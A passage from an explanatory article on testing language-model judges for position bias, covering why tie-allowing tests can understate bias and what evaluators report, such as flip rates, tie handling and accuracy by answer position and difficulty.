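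Allowing ties can also make a test for position bias too easy. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers, allowed ties, and concluded that position bias was negligible. Identical answers are the easiest to call a tie, so the result is weak evidence about answers that are merely close. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* similarly reports no position bias in the 2026 language models it tested as judges. Yet GPT-5.4 strongly favoured the first story in Mazur's benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary. Evaluators therefore need to test their own judge on the kind of comparison it will make.

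### What evaluators should report

Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate, the direction of the flips and accuracy together. For judges that can call ties, Zarei and colleagues add the share of pairs with a consistent winner and the flip rate among pairs without ties. With the checks for random inconsistency and difficulty, a useful report would include:

- **Both orders.** Give the results for each order before combining them, and state the rule for combining them. With more than two options, put the correct answer at every position.
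- **Flip rate.** Count flips towards the first and last positions separately, and give the rate of disagreement between identical runs for comparison.
- **Ties.** Separate "Equal" in one order from "Equal" in both, and don't merge either with flips that the evaluator has recorded as ties.
- **Accuracy by position and difficulty.** Show accuracy for each position of the correct answer, separately for easy and hard questions.

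The last item distinguishes the two models that averaged 70%, because position affects only one model's accuracy on the questions they can't reliably answer.

The measure of difficulty should not come from the answers being tested. It could come from the accuracy of other models, for example. Evaluators also need enough questions. If they divide 1,000 four-option questions into three levels of difficulty and ask each question in one order, each combination of level and position has only about 83 questions, and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points at 50% accuracy. Asking every question with the correct answer at each position raises the number to about 333 and halves the margin.
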